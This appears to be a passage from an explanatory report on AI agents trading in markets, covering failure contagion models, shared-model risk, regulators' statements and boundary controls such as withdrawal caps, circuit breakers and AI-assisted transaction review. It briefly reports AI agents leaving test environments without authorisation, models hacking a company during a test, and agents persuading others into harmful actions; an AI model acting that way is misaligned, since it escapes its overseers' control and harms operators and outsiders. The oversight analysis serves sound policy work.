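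More links between firms can contain a loss or spread it. Suppose ten lenders can each absorb a loss of $10 million. If one of them lends to all the principals and loses $40 million, it fails. If the ten share that loss equally, each loses $4 million and none fails. But if the loss is $200 million, sharing it equally means each loses $20 million and all ten fail.

### How one agent's failure reaches others

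In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) try to work out mathematically when agents' failures endanger the financial system. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the views are their own, and the August paper is preliminary.

They begin with a formula that banks use for loans, in which the expected loss is the probability of default times the share of the money lost times the amount owed. Their version for a single agent is:

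*expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × reach*

If an agent has a chance *h* of doing something harmful at each of *T* steps, it will do so at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. With a 0.1% chance at each of 100 steps, this is 9.5%. Severity depends on how much damage the action would do and whether someone notices and repairs it in time. Suppose a mistake would destroy half the value the agent can reach, but people detect 80% of mistakes in time and can fully repair half of those. This prevents 40% of the damage on average, so the severity is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the agent can reach a $50,000 account, the expected harm is 0.095 × 0.3 × $50,000, or about $1,430.

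Multiplying averages can underestimate the expected loss, because an attacker may make all three parts worse at once. The attacker could trick the agent into a harmful payment, hide the evidence and gain access to more accounts. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times what the averages implied. Attacks occurred in 3% of episodes but accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of episodes. Nagaraj and Lee chose the simulation's numbers to illustrate the problem, so these aren't estimates for real agents.

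The paper also says that the probability of harm grows more than proportionally with the number of steps an agent takes before a review, but its own formula gives less than proportional growth. Doubling the steps from 100 to 200 raises the probability from 9.5% to 18.1%, which is slightly less than double.

To study how failures spread, the paper uses a branching ratio, the average number of other agents that each failing agent causes to fail. It writes the ratio as:

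*cq + c′p*

The first part covers technical links, such as one agent relying on another's output. In the example below, *c* is the number of agents that rely on a failing agent, and *q* is the chance that each of them fails as a result. The second part covers agents persuading one another to take harmful actions, where *c′* is the number of agents that a failing agent can address, and *p* is the chance that it persuades each one.

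If the ratio is below 1, failures die out after an average total of 1 ÷ (1 − ratio). Above 1, they may spread through much of the market. The last column assumes a large market with random links:

| Technical links | Persuasion | Branching ratio | What one failure leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 0.2 | None | 0.8 | 5 failures on average |
| 4 × 0.3 | None | 1.2 | Possibly 31% of agents |
| 4 × 0.2 | 10 × 0.03 | 1.1 | Possibly 18% of agents |
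| 2 × 0.2 | 10 × 0.03 | 0.7 | 3.3 failures on average |
| None | 10 × 0.11 | 1.1 | Possibly 18% of agents |

An outbreak can stay small even when the ratio is above 1. In the second row, the first failure has about a 60% chance of dying out early. Cutting technical links may not stop failures from spreading, because agents can spread them by persuasion alone, as in the last row.

The threshold is useful for comparing ways to organise a market, but it is a poor measure of danger to people outside. It gives an agent with $50 the same weight as one with $50 million. The chances of transmission may also change during a crash, when counterparties have less money to absorb losses. Adding links doesn't always raise the ratio, because each link may then carry a smaller loss, as with the ten lenders.

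The assumption that links are random is also doubtful. On x402, money flows from many payers to a few recipients. If a popular data seller failed, thousands of agents might get bad data, while the failure of a typical buyer might affect nobody. Nagaraj and Lee say the main unsolved problem is measuring such quantities in real deployments.

### Why separating agents may not help

A fault in a shared model can make agents fail together even if they have no links to one another. Suppose each of 200 agents has a 1% chance of failing in a given week, so that two fail in an average week. If they fail independently, an average of six or seven fail in the worst 1% of weeks. If they all fail whenever their shared model does, and only then, the overall average is still two, but all 200 fail in the worst 1% of weeks.

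Adding agents reduces the share that fail in a bad week only if they fail independently. In the worst 1% of weeks, about 33 of 2,000 independent agents fail, which is under 2%, compared with over 3% of 200. If the agents all use the same model, the share stays at 100%. Splitting the 200 agents among ten sealed markets doesn't change this, because the faulty update reaches all ten on the same day.

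Real agents are probably somewhere between these extremes. Agents that run on the same model can have different instructions, data and tools, so a fault might affect only some of them. If it affected half, 100 of the 200 would fail together. Using models from several companies would reduce the shared exposure, but perhaps not by much, because different companies' models made similar errors in Spiro's forecasting test.

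Using different models also wouldn't stop agents from copying one another. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents that rely more on others' behavior when markets are under stress can fail together without sharing a model. This resembles the last step of the hypothetical crash, in which agents sell because prices are falling.

The paper concludes that only prevention, such as limiting how many agents depend on one model, can reduce the risk of harm that is both shared and irreversible. It rules out monitoring because it assumes that a reviewer has no chance to stop an irreversible action. That assumption fits dollars that have already been paid out, which an operator can't easily recover. It fits less well when the operator can reverse a transfer of credits in its own database, or hold a dollar payment for a day while someone checks it.

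### What financial authorities have said

Financial authorities warn that agents could endanger financial stability, but they also say that firms give agents little independence in the most important functions. The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026), found "little evidence at present" of generative AI trading entirely on its own. Financial firms were exploring agents that scan news, produce trading signals and prepare orders. The guidance warned that firms using the same models, data and infrastructure could behave alike and worsen market stress. It also warned that agents might interact in unexpected ways even without colluding, and that people couldn't realistically monitor every decision as the number of agents grew.

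In its final guidance, published in October, the FSB asks firms to set clear conditions under which an agent must get a person's approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the FSB warns in the final text of agents acting outside their intended limits and disrupting connected systems.

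In November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered what might happen if many agents responded to similar information. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee thinks they could move deposits and investments faster, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if each agent did what its principal wanted. An agent that moved its principal's savings out of a troubled bank would be protecting her, but thousands of agents doing the same could cause a run on it. The committee thinks agents have only limited use in systemically important functions so far.

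A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, supports this view. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions. Business Quarter adds that 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. The survey does not cover the whole UK financial sector.

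The Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England are working on Project Logos, which studies AI agents as portfolio managers in simulated markets. In an IMF note on payments, Davidovic and Tourpe described adoption of AI agents as early and limited.

Some of the authorities' most immediate concerns are about cyber attacks, not trading. LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns* reports that the Financial Policy Committee repeated its call for firms to prepare for attacks and operational failures after OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. The FSB also named cyber risk in an August letter to the G20 governments but didn't call autonomous agents a systemic risk, according to the blogger elmerdata in *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*. An attack could set off a crash like the one above if it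 corrupted a model that many agents use.

### Are agents too small to matter?

A crash among agents today would almost certainly not cause a crisis outside. By Hodge's highest estimate, agents' x402 payments total about $11,000 a month, and losing all of that would be too little to affect any bank. The FSB's 2022 assessment found no spillover from crypto-assets into wider financial markets, although their value had reached $2.6 trillion, 26 times that of the enlarged example market. An agent market would probably have to become very large, or involve much more borrowing, to do more damage outside than crypto-assets had done.

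But the amount agents pay one another is a poor measure of the danger from agents that work for banks and investors. An agent that sells $1 billion of shares for a pension fund doesn't need to trade with another agent. If many funds used the same model and it misinterpreted the same news, the crash could start in the stock market, without an agent market, a run on credits or a principal who had to sell. In the earlier table, a limit of five times equity produces $0.80 of further sales for each dollar sold when agents don't react, so the selling eventually stops. The agents' reactions add $0.30, which raises the total to $1.10 and makes the selling keep growing, whatever started the fall.

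## Which channels can a boundary close, and at what cost?

An operator can slow, tax or block much of what passes through its own systems. But many of the effects on outsiders are ordinary price changes, and blocking those can do more harm than good.

Suppose agents' demand raises the price of a GPU-hour from $2.00 to $2.20, and a university still buys 1,000 hours. The university pays $200 more, which the data centre receives. The higher price also encourages companies to build data centres and buyers to drop the work they value least. Economists call an effect that reaches other people through prices a pecuniary externality. Pollution is different because it harms the neighbours without giving anyone else a matching gain.

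### When a price change does harm

In *Pecuniary Externalities in Economies with Financial Frictions*, Dávila and Korinek (2016) find two cases in which a government could improve on the market's result even if it faced the same limits on insurance and borrowing as everyone else.

In the first case, people can't fully insure themselves. Suppose principals who have lost their savings have to sell GPU contracts to rich investors for $10,000 less than usual. The investors gain what the principals lose, but the principals needed the money more. With complete insurance markets, the two sides would have evened out this difference in need in advance. A fall in price can also help people who are short of money, if they are the buyers.

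In the second case, borrowing limits depend on prices. Suppose each of 200 principals owns $100,000 of GPU contracts and can borrow 60% of their value. If one of them sells in a hurry and pushes the price down by 1%, each of the others can borrow $600 less, or about $119,000 less in total. The seller has no reason to consider this effect on the others when deciding how much to borrow, so principals as a group tend to borrow too much.

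Forced sales alone don't prove that a government should intervene. In Dávila and Korinek's model, even very large forced sales can be efficient if people are fully insured and borrowing limits don't depend on prices.

When people borrow too much, a tax on debt can help. *Optimal macroprudential policy with preemptive bailouts* (2025) cites one result that a tax that varies with economic conditions corrects the problem, and another that easing borrowing limits during a crisis works better. Zaratiegui (2024) describes capital controls as another remedy, since they make foreign borrowing more expensive. But much of this research leaves out production, so it doesn't show how such controls affect investment and productivity.

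All this theory is about people, banks and countries, so applying it to agent markets is an inference. It suggests that operators should worry more about principals' debts than about higher GPU prices. It also gives some support to people who worry about jobs, because translators usually can't buy insurance against a fall in the price of translation.

### Slowing money and trades

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people could oversee exchanges between agent currencies and national money. They also discuss local currencies whose designers set a low limit on such exchanges. If the operator of the example market capped withdrawals at $1,000 a week for each of its 200 principals, its $4 million of reserves would last at least 20 weeks. The operator would have time to look for the missing $6 million, but the cap wouldn't replace any of it. Principals could still sell credits to one another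 privately, and someone who registered under ten names could withdraw $10,000 a week.

A delay gives people time to stop a theft or a mistake. UK payment firms can already hold a payment they suspect is fraudulent for up to 72 hours, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026). But an agent that needs compute today can't wait three days to pay for it. A conversion fee avoids the wait, but it lets prices inside and outside the boundary diverge, as in the GPU-hour example.

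Tomašev and colleagues propose staged circuit breakers for trading inside the market. If agents suddenly began trading much faster, or one group took most of a resource, the software would first raise fees or slow down the agents responsible. It could then pause all non-essential activity until someone had worked out what happened.

Evidence from ordinary exchanges gives some support for trading halts. In the 2010 flash crash, futures prices stabilised after an automatic five-second pause, but many individual shares kept falling. A halt in one market may therefore do little for the others, and it shuts out buyers who could have absorbed some of the selling.

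The same paper suggests tiny taxes on each interaction between agents. A tax of a tenth of a cent per message would add $1 to a negotiation of 1,000 messages, which might discourage agents from flooding each other with offers. The tax would be negligible on a $1 million trade but would add at least 10% to the price of a one-cent web page.

Position limits stop any one principal from selling enough to crash the market. They don't help if 200 principals each hold 0.5% of all GPU contracts and their agents run on the same faulty model. An operator could also limit the share of contracts held by agents on any one model. But it would have to know which model each agent used, and different models might still make the same mistake.

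### Separate chips and power

Giving agents their own data centre doesn't separate them from other buyers, because the chips come from the same factories and the electricity usually comes from the same grid. The effect on price depends on how much of the agents' capacity is additional, meaning that nobody would otherwise have built it. In an earlier example, a 5% increase in demand raised the price of compute by 10%. If the operator paid for 5% more capacity and all of it was additional, the price wouldn't rise. If companies would have built three fifths of that capacity anyway, the price would still rise by 6%.

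Separation can make a shortage worse. If an operator reserves 1,000 chips for its agents and they use an average of 600, then an average of 400 chips sit idle that other customers could have used.

An operator could instead limit how much compute its agents buy, but a principal could then run the same work elsewhere. A tax or connection charge on every data centre would be harder to avoid, but it would also raise costs for people who have nothing to do with agents.

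### Delaying or hiding prices

An operator could publish prices a day late. This would stop outside trading software from copying agents within seconds, but it would hardly affect a firm deciding whether to sign a one-year compute contract. Keeping prices private would be more effective, but agents that sell to outsiders have to quote them a price, and principals can tell anyone what their agents paid. If agents use x402, their payments appear on a public ledger, and no operator can delay their publication.

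Secrecy also deprives outsiders of forecasts that might have been useful. An operator could reduce the harm from bad forecasts by publishing how thin each market is and how many different models its traders use.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest protecting individual principals with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agent could prove that it can afford a GPU-hour at $2.08 without disclosing its $2.60 limit. The proof wouldn't help if a seller could work out the limit from the agent's bargaining habits.

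### Limiting what principals can lose

In the earlier example, a principal with $50,000 of credits lost $30,000 when the operator stopped withdrawals. Because she had borrowed enough to hold assets worth three times her equity, she also had to sell $60,000 of shares. A $10,000 limit on each principal's balance would have reduced her loss to $6,000 and the forced sale to $12,000. The limit has to cover gains as well as deposits. Otherwise, her balance could grow far beyond $10,000 while she borrowed against it elsewhere.

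The operator can refuse to lend to her, but it can't see her bank loans. Her lender could solve this by not counting credits as equity. She had no other equity, so she couldn't have borrowed the $100,000 she spent on shares and would have had no shares to sell. The drawback is that a principal with a profitable, honestly run agent couldn't borrow against her gains to finance a business.

A balance limit would also keep out firms that need to place large orders. The operator could set a higher limit for them, but a firm can fail owing much more than a household can.

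### Taxing or excluding what agents sell

Some online platforms have already restricted AI agents, according to Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*. A freelance platform could go further and accept only human work, or a government could tax or license what agents sell. People can easily get around each of these rules if they can submit an agent's work as their own.

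Such rules can also cost more than they save. Suppose agents sell a program for $1,000 and a programmer charges $3,000. The customer would choose the programmer only if a tax on the agents' program exceeded 200%. If the government instead banned the agents' program, the customer would pay $2,000 more, and the agents' principals would lose the $400 they earned after paying for compute. If the programmer could have earned $1,500 from other work in the same time, her $3,000 fee would leave her $1,500 better off. If the customer and the principals paid her that $1,500 directly, she would be as well off as under the ban, and they would be $900 better off in total.

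Someone would still have to find out who had lost work and collect the money. Tomašev and colleagues suggest broader support, such as unemployment insurance, benefits that people keep when they change jobs, and negative income taxes, which pay people whose earnings are low. They also recommend training people to work with AI, but cite evidence that retraining has given displaced workers only limited help.

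### The instruments compared

| Channel | Instrument | What still gets through | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Caps, fees and delays | Private sales of credits, payments in USDC | Principals wait for money | Moderate, from countries and stablecoins |
| Arbitrage | Halts, position limits and small taxes | Trading in other markets | Wider price gaps | Moderate, from ordinary exchanges |
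| Information in prices | Delayed or private prices | Leaks, quotes to customers, public ledgers | Outsiders lose useful forecasts | Weak, mostly reasoning |
| Shared inputs | Dedicated chips and power | Demand on the same factories and grid | Idle chips | Good that supply is shared, none on the instrument |
| Principals' wealth | Limits on balances and borrowing | Loans from outside lenders | Less money for useful projects | Mostly theory |
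| Competing output | Taxes, licences and human-only areas | People selling agents' work as their own | Customers pay more | Weak, no measured effects |

None of the ratings is based on a test of the instrument in a working agent market. Prediction Arena enforced spending and position limits on agents trading with real money, but it had no comparison group without those limits.

### Does a channel need a transaction for the boundary to matter?

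Only conversion, arbitrage and competing output need a transaction across the boundary. Rules at the boundary might therefore control these three channels, while shared inputs, information and wealth might need rules elsewhere.

This is a useful first guess, but it has exceptions in both directions. An operator can withhold its prices, although reading a price isn't a transaction. It can also limit how much a principal has at stake, and so how much she can lose in a crash. In the example market, agents also pay data centres through the operator's window. If the operator halved the $4.2 million they spend on compute each quarter, demand for chips would fall, unless the agents' principals paid the data centres directly.

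Some transactions bypass the operator, such as private sales of credits. A principal can also have her agent write a program, then download it and sell it under her own name.

A better test is whether people can get the same result without the operator's systems. If they can't, a boundary rule may work even when no money changes hands. Otherwise, the rule has to apply to someone they still depend on, such as a bank, a stablecoin issuer, a data centre or a grid operator. This test doesn't cover what people do afterwards. For example, a stake limit reduces a principal's loss, but only her lender decides whether she has to sell her shares.

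### Knowing who is behind an agent

Most of these rules require someone to know that a buyer is an agent, who its principal is, and sometimes which model it uses. Hodge found that agents can register an owner on a blockchain, but registration is voluntary, nobody verifies the claims, and most participants don't register. Agents' payments are also too small to trigger most checks based on value, and the number of payments exceeds nearly every limit designed for people.

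Tomašev and colleagues discuss making it illegal to trade with unregistered agents. An operator could also stop one person from posing as ten principals by requiring proof of personhood, such as an iris scan that shows each applicant is a different person. This raises privacy concerns, and it doesn't stop a firm from setting up ten subsidiaries to act as separate principals.

Xu proposes nearly the opposite: an agent would create its own identity as soon as it started running and begin trading without anyone's permission. If other agents stopped trusting it, it would lose the reputation it had built. That penalty is weak for an agent with little reputation to lose, because it can very easily create a new identity.

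Forfeiting a deposit would be a stronger penalty. Suppose an agent could gain $5,000 by cheating and had a one in five chance of being caught, in which case it would have to return the money. Cheating would still be profitable on average unless the agent also stood to lose a deposit of at least $20,000. Many small principals couldn't afford to lock up that much.

Card networks are starting to label agents. Payment Expert (2026) reports that an agent completed a payment within preset limits in a pilot by Mastercard and the bank Santander. Mastercard issues credentials that identify an agent to the companies handling its payments, but an agent that uses a person's ordinary card details might still look like a person.

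Identification also isn't enough if an agent can get past its technical limits. In 2026, some AI agents left their test environments without authorisation. The limits also have to keep applying when an agent moves to another computer. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a design for agent economies but leaves open how to translate these limits between different manufacturers' secure hardware.

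### How checks make a market less useful

An operator could have a person approve everything that leaves the market. An hour's review at $80 would add 8% to the price of a $1,000 program, but even ten seconds of review at $36 an hour would add 10 cents to the price of a one-cent web page. The operator could exempt small orders, but an agent could split a large order into many small ones.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that AI overseers check transactions first. A second automated system would hold suspicious ones and collect evidence, and people would judge only the hardest cases. False alarms could still overwhelm the human reviewers. Suppose 100 of every million transactions are harmful, and the first overseer catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 10,098 transactions, only 99 of them harmful. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take people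 more than 800 hours, so the second system would have to dismiss most of the false alarms without missing the real cases.

More checks slow sales and raise prices, and at some point customers will stop buying. If the operator of the example market closed it completely, agents would lose $3.0 million of outside sales a quarter. A reasonable compromise might be to check every delivery that could do irreversible damage and only a sample of the others, but the operator would have to recognise the dangerous deliveries in advance.

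### When other markets stay open

Principals who dislike one operator's rules can go elsewhere. The crypto exchange OKX launched a market in June where agents hire and pay one another without human approval, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). In October, agents at an event in Abu Dhabi bought coffee from shops and paid each other for services in USDC. Their purchases totaled just over $1,000, according to Khaleej Times' *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026), so open markets may still be tiny.

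Suppose a strict market causes half as much harm per dollar traded as an open one. If all trade moved to the strict market, total harm would fall by 50%. If 60% of trade stayed in the open market, total harm would fall by only 20%. Total harm could rise if the open market attracted new trade.

Tomašev and colleagues expect a similar problem among agents. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so it may lose customers to agents with fewer checks. They suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge more, but customers would pay more only if they trusted the certificates and cared about the harm the checks prevent.

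An operator also has too little reason to protect outsiders. Suppose a safeguard costs $60,000 and prevents an expected loss of $200,000, of which only $40,000 would fall on the operator and its principals. The safeguard is worth buying overall, but the operator has no financial reason to buy it. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of cyber attacks, parties acting alone underinvest in prevention for this reason, and the shortfall is larger when damage can spread further. A law that required the safeguard, or made the operator pay for outsiders' losses, could solve the problem if rival operators couldn't avoid the law by moving abroad.

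Regulators may find it easier to supervise companies that many markets share. Because nearly all x402 payments are in USDC, a rule for USDC's issuer would affect almost every seller on x402, though agents could switch to another token. A rule written for x402 itself might also become outdated quickly. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) reports that x402's volumes have fallen substantially and that nobody knows whether competing payment standards will converge.

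Common standards would help regulators trace agents across markets, but would also make it easier for agents to leave a strict market for an open one. Tomašev and colleagues want both open standards and control over permeability. These goals may be compatible only if every market that uses the standards enforces similar rules.

### Rules and pilots so far

No government seems to have adopted rules specifically for the boundary of an agent market. The closest official work, in the UK, mostly concerns agents that act for consumers in the human economy.

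The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) chose 21 firms from 199 applicants for a testing programme that runs from 13 July to 31 December 2026 and focuses on payments by agents. Russell (2026) says in *TrueLayer selected for FCA's Supercharged Sandbox to test agentic payments* that his company will test agents that pay from consumers' bank accounts. Mastercard planned to open its own test environment, Proto, in August. Proto would let retailers see whether shopping agents can find and understand their products, according to Rolfe in *Mastercard selects UK to test agentic AI commerce*. Neither description mentions agents trading with one another.

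In November, the FCA published guidance for firms that offer agents in financial services. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA's main concern is agents that move money, arrange loans or invest, rather than only give information. Firms have to work out which of these activities need authorisation. The FCA also plans a framework covering agents' identity, authority, accountability and execution, and will require firms to report significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Legal 500. Those reports could eventually provide evidence on which limits work.

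Four UK regulators, including the FCA, have said that existing consumer law applies to AI products and that businesses remain responsible for what their agents do, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). But the law firm Pinsent Masons says that it is unclear who is liable when an agent's payment goes wrong, and that the current authentication rules don't suit agents because they were written for human payers. The UK Treasury has consulted on how to change the rules on authentication, consent and liability.

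Tomašev and colleagues recommend pilots on narrower tasks, such as managing a university campus's electricity or a city's delivery vehicles. A pilot could also test the boundary. For example, an operator could randomly assign principals to different withdrawal delays or stake limits, then compare their losses, borrowing and use of other markets. The operator would need the principals' permission to collect data from banks and rival markets, because many of the ways around a boundary don't appear in its own records.
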